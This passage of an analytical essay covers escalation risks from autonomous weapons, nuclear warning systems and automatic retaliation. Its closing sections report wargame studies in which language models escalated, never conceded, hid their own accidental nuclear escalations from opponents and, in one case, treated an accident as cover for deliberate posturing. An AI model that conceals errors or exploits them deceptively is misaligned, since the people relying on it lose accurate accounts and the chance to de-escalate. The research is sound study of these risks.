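Wong said that the machines had escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage, and that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". RAND's report on the game, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The sequence of moves supports Wong's point about surprise more clearly than the conclusion about speed. The blockade confused the Americans because they couldn't see the reason for it, and they would have been just as confused if a slow computer had ordered it. People decided to sink the submarine. Much of the trouble also came from software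 that planned operations. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this risk as reliance on brittle recommendations that planners can't inspect.

RAND attributed the escalation to how each side mixed people and machines. The allies left most decisions to people and exposed mainly machines to risk, which should make escalation less likely. China did the opposite, leaving many decisions to machines while people crewed its submarines. But the allies' caution also left them reacting to China, which largely chose when to escalate.

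One game can't show how likely any of this is. The players, the scenario and chance all affect the outcome, and nobody played the same crisis without autonomous weapons for comparison. Even if chance were the only problem, a single game that escalates would be statistically compatible with any escalation rate above about 2.5 per cent. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios. Wong defended wargames by citing the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that haven't occurred to them, and by that standard the blockade was a useful result.

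### When only machines are lost

The deaths on the submarine changed the course of RAND's wargame far more than the loss of the cargo ship or the aircraft did. This fits an argument that The Forge, an Australian defence publication, attributes to supporters of autonomous weapons: these weapons are less likely to cause escalation because they put fewer people at risk.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the argument with wargames in which national security professionals faced a crisis after the other side shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who had lost a drone responded with more restraint. President Trump showed similar restraint in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. He called off a retaliatory air strike, saying it was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

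If people mind losing drones less, though, they may attack drones more often. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft may have seemed low-risk for this reason, and those attacks brought in the forces that sank the submarine. Altmann and Sauer also cite an earlier CNAS wargame as evidence that governments use drones where they would have hesitated to risk a crew. If a government attacked drones four times as often as it would attack crewed aircraft, and each attack were a third as likely to provoke a military reply, the number of replies would still rise by a third.

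The same indifference makes drones worse at deterring an attack. RAND reported that crewed systems may deter attacks better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attacker expects more retaliation for killing people.

Lin-Greenberg's evidence is also about people, and people don't choose the replies in the two-swarm scenario. A swarm would show the same restraint only if its developers had programmed it to. Human restraint could still matter a few seconds later. If the swarms have destroyed each other and nobody has died, both governments can treat the incident as an expensive accident. A war would require a further step, such as stray fire hitting a crewed ship or a leader concluding that the other side's attack was deliberate.

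Laird expects fear to push leaders towards that conclusion. A government facing weapons that can strike at machine speed may want to strike first, because it could be much weaker if it waited. Restraint over lost drones does nothing to prevent this kind of preemption.

### Why armies might never allow it

Some scholars doubt that armies will give automated systems enough control for such a cycle to start. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that AI succeeds in business because companies have plenty of data, many opportunities to train their systems, and the rule of law, whereas wars are rare, confusing and lawless. Lindsay suggests that predictions of war "at machine speed" will keep failing to come true.

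His best historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American project to shoot down ballistic missiles with a largely automated system. Its supporters argued that the system had to be automated to act quickly enough. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from the project's panel on computing because he believed nobody could make the software reliable. Engineers couldn't test it under realistic conditions before a war, and the enemy could change its weapons and decoys when it attacked.

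Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only when people fix it while it is in use. The armed forces flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

Altmann and Sauer also believe that nobody can test in advance how two swarms will interact. Lindsay infers from this that automation will disappoint the people who plan it, while Altmann and Sauer infer that it will surprise the people who use it. Both could be right, depending on what an army tries to automate. Lindsay's argument is strong for software that would run a campaign, but weaker for software that shoots back at a muzzle flash, which needs little data and no understanding of the war. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer thought it was already feasible to convert a remotely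 controlled drone to fire by itself when it recognised a simple pattern.

AI models have improved greatly since Lindsay wrote, but this answers only part of his case. An army still can't rehearse its first battle against a rival whose systems are secret. A long war helps more because armies that fight every day collect data and can repair their software between battles, though what they learn may not apply to the next enemy.

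Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, objects instead that commanders want to keep control of their forces. A weapon that might start a war without orders, or shoot at its own side, is a liability to the officer responsible for it. Altmann and Sauer accept that the fear of very fast friendly fire gives armies a reason to keep people involved. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, expressed this caution in 2026. He could imagine AI determining what to hit, but said people must be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

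Fear of a faster enemy works against this caution. In 2016 Robert Work said that the United States would let machines decide only where events move faster than people can react, such as in cyber or electronic warfare, but conceded that a less scrupulous rival might force it to reconsider. CNAS (2021) reports that American and Chinese scholars have both predicted combat too fast for people to control, which the Americans called "hyperwar" and the Chinese called a battlefield "singularity".

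Caution may also weaken just as the two-swarm scenario begins. Players in RAND's game changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve. Switching on full autonomy is a convincing threat partly because it removes the person who might hold fire. Automatic cyber retaliation is appealing for the same reason and carries the same risk.

### What armies have fielded

Weapons that automatically shoot down incoming missiles have long been in service. An active protection system on an armoured vehicle, for example, tries to intercept anti-tank rockets without waiting for the crew. Like blocking traffic on a computer network, this can't start a cycle of retaliation by itself, because the system destroys only the rocket and doesn't attack the launcher.

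Weapons that search for their own targets are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, activists at UN talks in Geneva said that armed drones able to strike independently had been used a few times in conflict zones but not widely, according to an agency report in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The same month, North Korea boasted of a torpedo system that uses AI.

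Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The figure shows how important drones have become, but it is weak evidence of autonomy because it includes drones that people fly remotely.

A drone that picks its own target is also only half of a reaction cycle, because the other side would need a machine that responded to it automatically. The activists' claim does not establish whether two autonomous weapons have ever kept responding to each other without human decisions. Such an exchange would be hard to recognise in Ukraine, since two armies already at war keep shooting whether or not their machines provoke each other. The Patriot accidents of 2003 are much better documented, but only one side had a machine that fired, so they are evidence about false identification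 and not about cycles. Scharre, Altmann and Sauer, and RAND base their arguments on markets, scenarios and a game.

In April 2026 the United States revised its doctrine on choosing targets, the official guidance on what its forces may fire at and how they decide. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, according to the document, humans now initiate each action, but future systems could have AI initiate actions while people monitor them. In Scharre's terms, this is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The document adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon responded that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

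On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the US armed forces. The command was still a concept when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the plan, which gives officials until 1 October 2027 to establish a path to it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had issued guidance with earlier deadlines.

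The US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems, and artillery and similar weapons by the 2028 fiscal year. If a rival does the same, the two-swarm scenario will depend much more on where the two forces meet and what their software is allowed to do there.

### Keeping the swarms apart

Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers to limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and to put some targets, such as nuclear weapons, off limits. They thought it unlikely that any country with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability.

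A minimum distance would be less restrictive than a complete ban on encounters. The distance needed is roughly the weapon's speed multiplied by the time people need to intervene. The table gives this distance for a small drone that flies at 30 metres a second and a missile that travels one kilometre a second.

| Weapon | Distance that gives 10 seconds | Distance that gives 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
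| **Small drone** | 300 metres | 9 kilometres |
| **Missile** | 10 kilometres | 300 kilometres |

Keeping opposing systems apart is most useful against small drones. It gives people no extra time against jamming, which travels at the speed of light, and keeping missiles 300 kilometres apart would be impractical in many crises. Distance also works only if a swarm holds its fire until something crosses the line. If the swarm shoots at whatever looks like a launch on the far side, people gain time only after the first shot.

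A distance rule would be much easier to check than a rule about software, because radar can show where a drone is. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, and a government could change the program within minutes of an inspection. If the distance rule applied to every armed drone, nobody would need to know which ones were autonomous.

Countries already have agreements to prevent dangerous encounters between crewed ships and aircraft. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricts dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks, but it does not fully cover drones. CNAS (2024) describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft, and notes that this would have broken the agreement if the other aircraft had had a crew.

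Horowitz and Scharre have proposed closing such gaps with an autonomous incidents agreement. Governments could agree, for example, on how close an autonomous vessel may come to another country's ships and how it should signal its next move. If vessels behaved predictably, a sudden turn would be less likely to look like an attack. Such an agreement should help most in peacetime and in a crisis, which is when Altmann and Sauer's scenario takes place. Once a war has begun, neither side has much reason to keep to it.

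In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, which may also let them talk after one. No official could use it to stop an exchange that lasts 1.4 seconds, but it could help each government decide afterwards whether the other meant to attack. A side that knew its own swarm had made the first mistake could say so before the other retaliated with crewed forces.

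Contrite tit-for-tat works only if the guilty side recognises its error. Altmann and Sauer suggest a "glass box", a secure recorder that stores what a weapon's sensors detected and what commands passed between it and its operators. Each country would keep its own records, and an international monitoring body could ask for them if it suspected illegal use. The glass box would also store the time of the command to fire and a hash, a short code calculated from the record. If anyone altered the record later, the code would no longer match. They designed the glass box to check whether people had controlled the weapon, but it could also establish who shot first. The recordings could therefore let the guilty side recognise its error, provided investigators can read them before the governments act.

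### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version, still in force in June 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" leaves room for weapons that fire without approval. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or consult an operator if it can't complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. That could limit a runaway exchange, but only if the permitted time is very short. A one-minute limit would allow about 270 replies at the pace of the two swarms with guns.

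In a June 2026 memo, President Trump ordered an updated directive to take account of AI's rapid progress. The memo also called for faster military use of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. Any national directive has the same limit that applied to the river guns. It governs only one side's reaction rule, but the loop gain depends on the rules of both sides.

International rules could cover both sides, and most governments say they want such rules. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the five votes against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

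The decision fell to a conference in Geneva the following month, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. An expert group had already drafted elements for an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed talks on new rules. But the conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

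On 21 November the members agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether to make it legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

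The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on targeting people would not apply to two swarms that shot only at each other's drones. The ban on unpredictable weapons might apply, but an inspector who tested each swarm separately could find both predictable, even if they behaved unpredictably together.

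## Nuclear warning systems and automatic retaliation

Two swarms of automated weapons could finish a battle before anyone gave an order, but a nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia, which gives people a few minutes to decide whether a warning is real. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet officer used those minutes and correctly doubted his computer's warning of a missile attack.

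### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Soviet ground radars could detect American warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left at most 15 minutes' warning. The Soviet Union had recently added Oko, a satellite system designed to give about 30 minutes' warning by detecting the bright exhaust of missiles taking off. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker that checked Oko's alarms when a siren went off shortly after midnight. By his account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), a screen showed the word "launch", and the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Oko reported a second launch a minute later, then three more, and its message changed to "missile strike".

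Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. The main one, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was the small number of missiles, since he expected the United States to open a war with a barrage. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual. The alert had passed nearly 30 checks, and he wasn't sure that was possible in the circumstances. He knew the software well because his main job was to fine-tune it. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), Oko had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

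He phoned the duty officer at army headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were 50-50.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that sunlight caused the alarm, though they call this a guess. The satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were almost in line, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. As different clouds did so, the system would have counted more launches. Five reports with the same cause were hardly better evidence than one, just as many drones in a swarm might misread the same glint. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic, which viewed the American missile fields from a different angle.

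### What stood between Petrov and a launch

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though he is often called the man who saved the world. He may not even have controlled whether the alarm reached his superiors. Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov recalled staff there phoning him for more information.

Three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Staff at any of them could have recognised the alarm as false. If none had, the General Staff and the political leaders would probably have issued at most a preliminary command to prepare the forces to retaliate. Soviet plans at the time relied on absorbing an attack before answering it, so a launch would have had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The BBC describes retaliation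 as almost certain, which is hard to reconcile with those plans. Still, nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and he didn't know at the time.

The delay gave time for data from other sensors to contradict the satellite warning. It also let Petrov consider that an attack with five missiles made little military sense, which the software could not take into account. A programmer could have written a rule for this, but only by thinking of it beforehand. However, people who have time to think may not use it. Petrov believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on.

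Plans that require a launch before the enemy's missiles land give people much less opportunity to doubt a warning. Podvig has written elsewhere that short warning times make the procedures for assessing information and making a decision almost automatic, with little or no time to recognise an error.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A country that fears losing its weapons may see a false alarm as a reason to attack. Thomas Schelling described how two countries that both prefer peace might go to war because each fears that the other will strike first, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. One country may fear an attack only because the other fears one from it.

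The following payoffs are illustrative. Peace is worth 0, and every kind of nuclear war is worse.

| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0 | −150 |
| **You strike** | −50 | −100 |

If the other side waits, you do best to wait too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the other side is about to strike, striking at once reduces your loss from 150 to 100, because you destroy some of the enemy's weapons and use weapons of your own that you would otherwise lose.

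Let p be the probability that the other side will strike. Waiting costs 150p on average. Striking costs 50(1 − p) + 100p, or 50 + 50p. Striking is therefore the better choice when

150p > 50 + 50p, or p > ½

More generally, let f be the loss from striking a side that was going to wait, s the loss from being struck while waiting, and b the loss if both strike. Striking is better when

p > f / (f + s − b)

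The first-strike advantage, s − f, is how much worse it is to be hit first than to hit first. If it grows because f falls or s rises, the threshold falls. In the table, b is always 100.

| Loss from striking first (f) | Loss from being struck first (s) | First-strike advantage | Probability of attack above which striking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90** | 110 | 20 | 90% |
| **50** | 150 | 100 | 50% |
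| **20** | 180 | 160 | 20% |

A threshold of 20 per cent may not be safe even between two governments that don't want war, because each has to consider what the other expects. Suppose that each government is equally likely to be any of ten kinds, and neither knows which kind the other is. One kind attacks regardless. The second attacks if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 5 per cent, the third if it is above 15 per cent, and so on up to the tenth, at 85 per cent.

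The first kind alone makes the chance of an attack 10 per cent. That is enough for the second kind to attack, which raises the chance to 20 per cent. The third kind then attacks too, and the same reasoning applies to each remaining kind until all ten attack. If the first-strike advantage were 20 points smaller, every threshold would be 10 percentage points higher. The second kind would then attack only if the chance were above 15 per cent, so the chance would stay at 10 per cent.

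Fear can grow in this escalation without either side moving a weapon, because each government responds to a prediction of what the other will do, as Oesterheld's programs do when they simulate each other. Real governments presumably don't follow such a chain of predictions to its end, and leaders who dread nuclear war may put the loss from starting one far above 20 or 50. The example shows why a small change in the first-strike advantage can matter so much, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a war is.

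### What an alarm does to the calculation

The same formula applies to a warning that missiles are already on their way, where p is now the probability that the warning is correct. If it is correct, launching at once results in a loss of 100, and waiting for the explosions results in a loss of 150. If it is false, launching starts a war and results in a loss of 50, while waiting results in no loss.

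Suppose a warning system raises an alarm on 90 per cent of nights with a real attack and on one in 1,000 nights without one. In quiet times, the chance of an attack on a given night might be 1 in 100,000, and an alarm would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. In a crisis, the chance might be 1 in 100, and the same alarm would be right about 90 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 50 per cent, a government following the formula would ignore the alarm in quiet times but launch after the same alarm in a crisis.

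Petrov also observed that the warning showed only five missiles. If one real attack in 100 would look that small, but half of false alarms would, then in the crisis the probability of a real attack drops from 90 to about 15 per cent, and the government should wait. The figures are invented, but they show how one piece of background knowledge can outweigh a sensor reading that the system rates as highly reliable.

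### Forces that can wait

A second strike is a nuclear reply by forces that have survived an attack. A country whose missiles are likely to survive, for example on submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving, has little to gain by launching them early. In the formula, s is then close to b, and the threshold approaches 100 per cent. With f at 50, cutting the difference between s and b from 50 to 5 raises the threshold from 50 to 91 per cent.

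Survivable forces also deter the other side, because a first strike against them would still bring devastating retaliation. That raises the attacker's f, and therefore the attacker's threshold. So North's submarines make both governments less inclined to strike first. They also give people much more time. If the missiles will still be there tomorrow, North can wait to see whether anything explodes, find out who was responsible and ask South what happened.

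*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) considers whether AI could take this time away. Drones and software that combines data from many sensors might track missile trucks almost in real time, and seabed sensors might detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters. A country that thought its forces had become visible might feel pressure to use them first.

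He doubts that such tracking would be good enough for an attack. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres from its last known position when a missile arrived half an hour later, and the attacker would have to find nearly all the trucks at once. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily send messages, and a very large number of sensors would be needed. A government could still become afraid of an attack without proof that it would succeed.

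Surviving missiles also need someone to order their launch. An attack that killed the leaders and cut communications might leave hundreds of missiles intact but unused. The Soviet Union built a system for this case.

### Perimeter

The Soviet system Perimeter is often called "Dead Hand" in the West. It began operating in 1985, according to a Wired account summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. The Wired account draws on an interview with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich.

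In his book *The Dead Hand*, which Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes, David Hoffman gives three conditions for its use:

- Senior leaders had given permission in advance because they feared an attack.
- Seismic sensors showed that nuclear weapons had hit the ground.
- All communications with the leaders were lost.

Duty officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast a launch order to the remaining missiles.

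Horowitz notes that in most accounts the system passes launch authority to people in this way, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In other accounts, the final step needed no person. The Moscow Times (2020), for example, mentions reports of a system that would trigger missile launches automatically. The version with officers seems better supported, but much of the evidence comes from the recollections of former Soviet officials, and outsiders can't inspect the system. According to an Interfax report in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Russia has modernised the system.

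If Hoffman is right, the alarm of 1983 could not have set Perimeter off, because it was caused by sunlight on clouds, which doesn't shake the ground. A leader who trusted the system might even have felt less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow whether or not he survived. The weakness is that the officers in the bunker, with all communications lost, could not have phoned anyone, as Petrov did, or checked the sensor readings against another source. If a nuclear weapon had exploded by accident during a crisis and communications had also failed, they might not have been able to tell the accident from an attack.

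Perimeter's secrecy is also odd if its purpose was to frighten the United States. The system reportedly began operating in 1985 but became an open secret only in 1993. Until then it could deter only those Americans who had somehow learned of it, though it could still reassure Soviet leaders.

### A threat that nobody can withdraw

An enemy might doubt a threat of nuclear retaliation, because retaliating can't undo an attack and may bring another. The threat is even harder to believe when it serves a lesser aim, such as keeping conquered territory. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that automation can make such threats more believable. They compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to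 avoid a crash.

In the scenario used to test the idea, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides himself whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically when Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

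In the first experiment, 800 members of the British public each read one version. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of an accidental Russian launch about 13 points higher. About 20 per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

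The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentences that said whether a computer or Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found the automatic threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

In the third, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat when it was automatic. But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions and did not consider an accident more likely with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimate for the automatic system, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

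These results give moderate support to the idea that an automatic threat can make some people back down, but not to any single explanation. The members of Parliament who read both versions could have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the enemy that the system exists and is switched on. None of the respondents faced a real crisis or had to bear the consequences of their answer.

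If automation prevents people from cancelling retaliation in a moment of weakness, it also prevents them from cancelling it for a good reason, such as a false alarm. Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once in 20 years and people recognise 19 out of 20. Suppose also that the chance of a deliberate attack is 1 per cent a year, and that automatic retaliation would halve that chance. With people in control, the yearly risk of nuclear war is about 1.25 per cent, including 0.25 percentage points from false alarms. With automatic retaliation, it is about 5.5 per cent, including 5 percentage points from false alarms. On these assumptions, automation reduces the total risk only if serious false alarms occur less than once in about 190 years.

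A system that waits for nuclear explosions, as most accounts say Perimeter did, should have far fewer false alarms than one that reacts to a launch or an approaching aircraft, as in the Estonian scenario. Designers could also include an override, but an enemy who knows about it could hope that someone will use it, which restores some of the uncertainty that the automation removed.

If both sides automate retaliation, an error in one system would set off the other, as with the two swarms, and the side whose system made the error could not stop either one. Similarly, if both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels, they crash because neither can swerve.

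### Which governments are tempted to automate

Automatic retaliation seems most valuable to a government that doubts it could retaliate any other way. Horowitz argues that governments more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, because they need its speed less and have more reason to worry about its errors. Less confident governments may accept the errors. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

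His evidence comes mainly from comparing the United States with Russia. In 2016, while the US Air Force was developing its nuclear-capable B-21 bomber, General Robin Rand said he planned on a crew because "I like the man in the loop". In 2022, the United States committed to human involvement in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Outside experts dispute whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment.

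Two countries can't establish a general rule, particularly when they differ in many other ways. Horowitz offers another explanation, that autocrats distrust their own soldiers. A dictator who worries that an officer might refuse a launch order could see automation as a way to do without the officer. Russia's choices fit this explanation about as well as they fit the idea that it has little confidence in its second strike. China is harder to explain either way, because it is an autocracy with far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, yet it has publicly supported human control over their use. But making a public statement is much easier than giving up a useful weapon, so China's position doesn't refute Horowitz. He acknowledges that the evidence on AI in nuclear forces is still too limited for strong claims.

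A large nuclear arsenal does not necessarily make a government confident that it could retaliate after an attack. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it built Perimeter, but feared that an attack could kill everyone with the authority to use them. Faster conventional warfare, including the autonomous swarms discussed earlier, could create the same fear in governments that are now confident. Horowitz warns that such a government might give commanders launch authority in advance or plan to launch on warning.

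He also thinks militaries pass through stages in their use of a new technology. At first they tend to trust it too much, and this is when he thinks AI is most dangerous in nuclear systems. After some failures they may trust it too little, before they learn from experience how far to trust it. Too little trust is also a problem, because good software might recognise a false alarm sooner and give leaders more time. But Lindsay's point that wars are too rare to learn from applies even more to nuclear war. Developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, so its mistakes might persist.

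### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France agreed on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches. War on the Rocks described this as a possible first step towards a commitment by all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, if Russia and China could be persuaded to join. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was then the only one of the five without such a commitment, and it had still made none when Schwartz and Horowitz published their article in January 2026.

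ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses why the agreement between the United States and China is only a starting point. The agreement covers the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but the 1983 error occurred much earlier in the process, when software classified flashes of light as missiles. A government could keep its promise and still let AI interpret sensor data, rank threats and recommend a response. It could also employ fewer officers to question the results. A president with six minutes to decide would then be in control, but might have no better source of information than the software.

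Perimeter would probably also satisfy the promise, as long as an officer in the bunker had to launch the command rockets. A fully automatic version would break it, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two versions apart.

Horowitz favours an agreement that would keep a person in the decision to launch while allowing AI to help detect attacks. He would combine it with training the software's users to know when to distrust it. He concedes that the governments least sure of surviving a first strike may refuse to sign, because they have the most to gain from a system that retaliates without them.

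## Language models on both sides of a simulated crisis

A language model could advise a leader in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report from July 2023 that the US Department of Defense was testing five large language models as planners in a simulated conflict. An engineer could write the river guns' reaction rule line by line, but a language model's rule comes from its training and the wording of its instructions. Researchers therefore have to discover the rule by watching how the model acts in simulations.

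Several researchers have put language models in charge of both sides of a simulated crisis. Their games use untimed turns, so the results are evidence of how models respond to each other's moves, but not of how fast a crisis between them would unfold.

### The first wargames

Rivera and colleagues ran 14-day simulations of eight invented countries, all controlled by the same model. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and could message each other. Another model then summarised the consequences. Some simulations began in peacetime, others just after an invasion or a cyberattack.

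All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Every model escalated early in every scenario, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, according to the summary of the results in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

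*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The models also did not properly account for differences between opponents.

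### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne's own experiment gave models more time to learn about each other. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had many more warheads and the other a much larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

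On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then chose a signal, which stated what it intended to do, and an action, which could be different. Neither saw the other's choices until both had committed, so a signal couldn't influence the opponent's move on the same turn. It could only affect how much the opponent trusted later signals.

The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne ranked on a scale they couldn't see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to the starting positions was 0, and all-out conventional war was 100. Nuclear-level actions began at 125, with an announcement that a country was considering nuclear weapons. A limited nuclear strike was 450, a threat against major cities was 850, and an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population was 1,000.

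The side that chose the higher-ranked action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points ended the game. Otherwise, the side with more territory won when time ran out.

### How the models responded to nuclear moves

The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe its next move. For actions ranked at 450 or above, he gives the rate as 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

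Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The figures support a weaker claim, because he reports that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after nuclear moves but not how often they did so after conventional ones. If the rate after conventional moves was 10 per cent, nuclear moves were fairly effective, but if it was 40 per cent, they made de-escalation less likely. The figures don't give a loop gain either, since the other 75 per cent includes opponents who stayed at the same level.

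None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic gesture of restraint. They de-escalated only by using less force. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of moves.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose an action ranked at 450 or above. Payne describes this as nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, but that threshold also includes threats against cities, which rank above limited strikes. All-out nuclear attacks occurred only three times.

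### Accidents that no model admitted

Two of those three attacks were accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, ranked at 950, and in another it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, ranked at 725. The accident rule turned both into all-out attacks. Gemini 3 Flash chose the third all-out attack deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario played under instructions that whoever struck first would probably survive.

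GPT-5.2 therefore never chose the highest level itself. But 950 was only one step below it, so any accident there meant an all-out attack. Stopping at 950 carries at least a 5 per cent risk of such an attack.

Accidents happened 46 times, affecting 18 of the 21 games. Payne's models had information about their own accidents, as contrite tit-for-tat requires, and were instructed to consider telling the opponent, but none ever did. In one game Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

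The models also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances, but his data suggest that the models had good reason to assume intent. When Claude took actions ranked above 200, it exceeded its own signal at least 60 per cent of the time. Accidents happened at most 15 per cent of the time, so they can explain only a minority of these cases, and an opponent that assumed Claude had meant to escalate was usually right. Apologies would have been hard to believe for the same reason.

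### What a deadline changed

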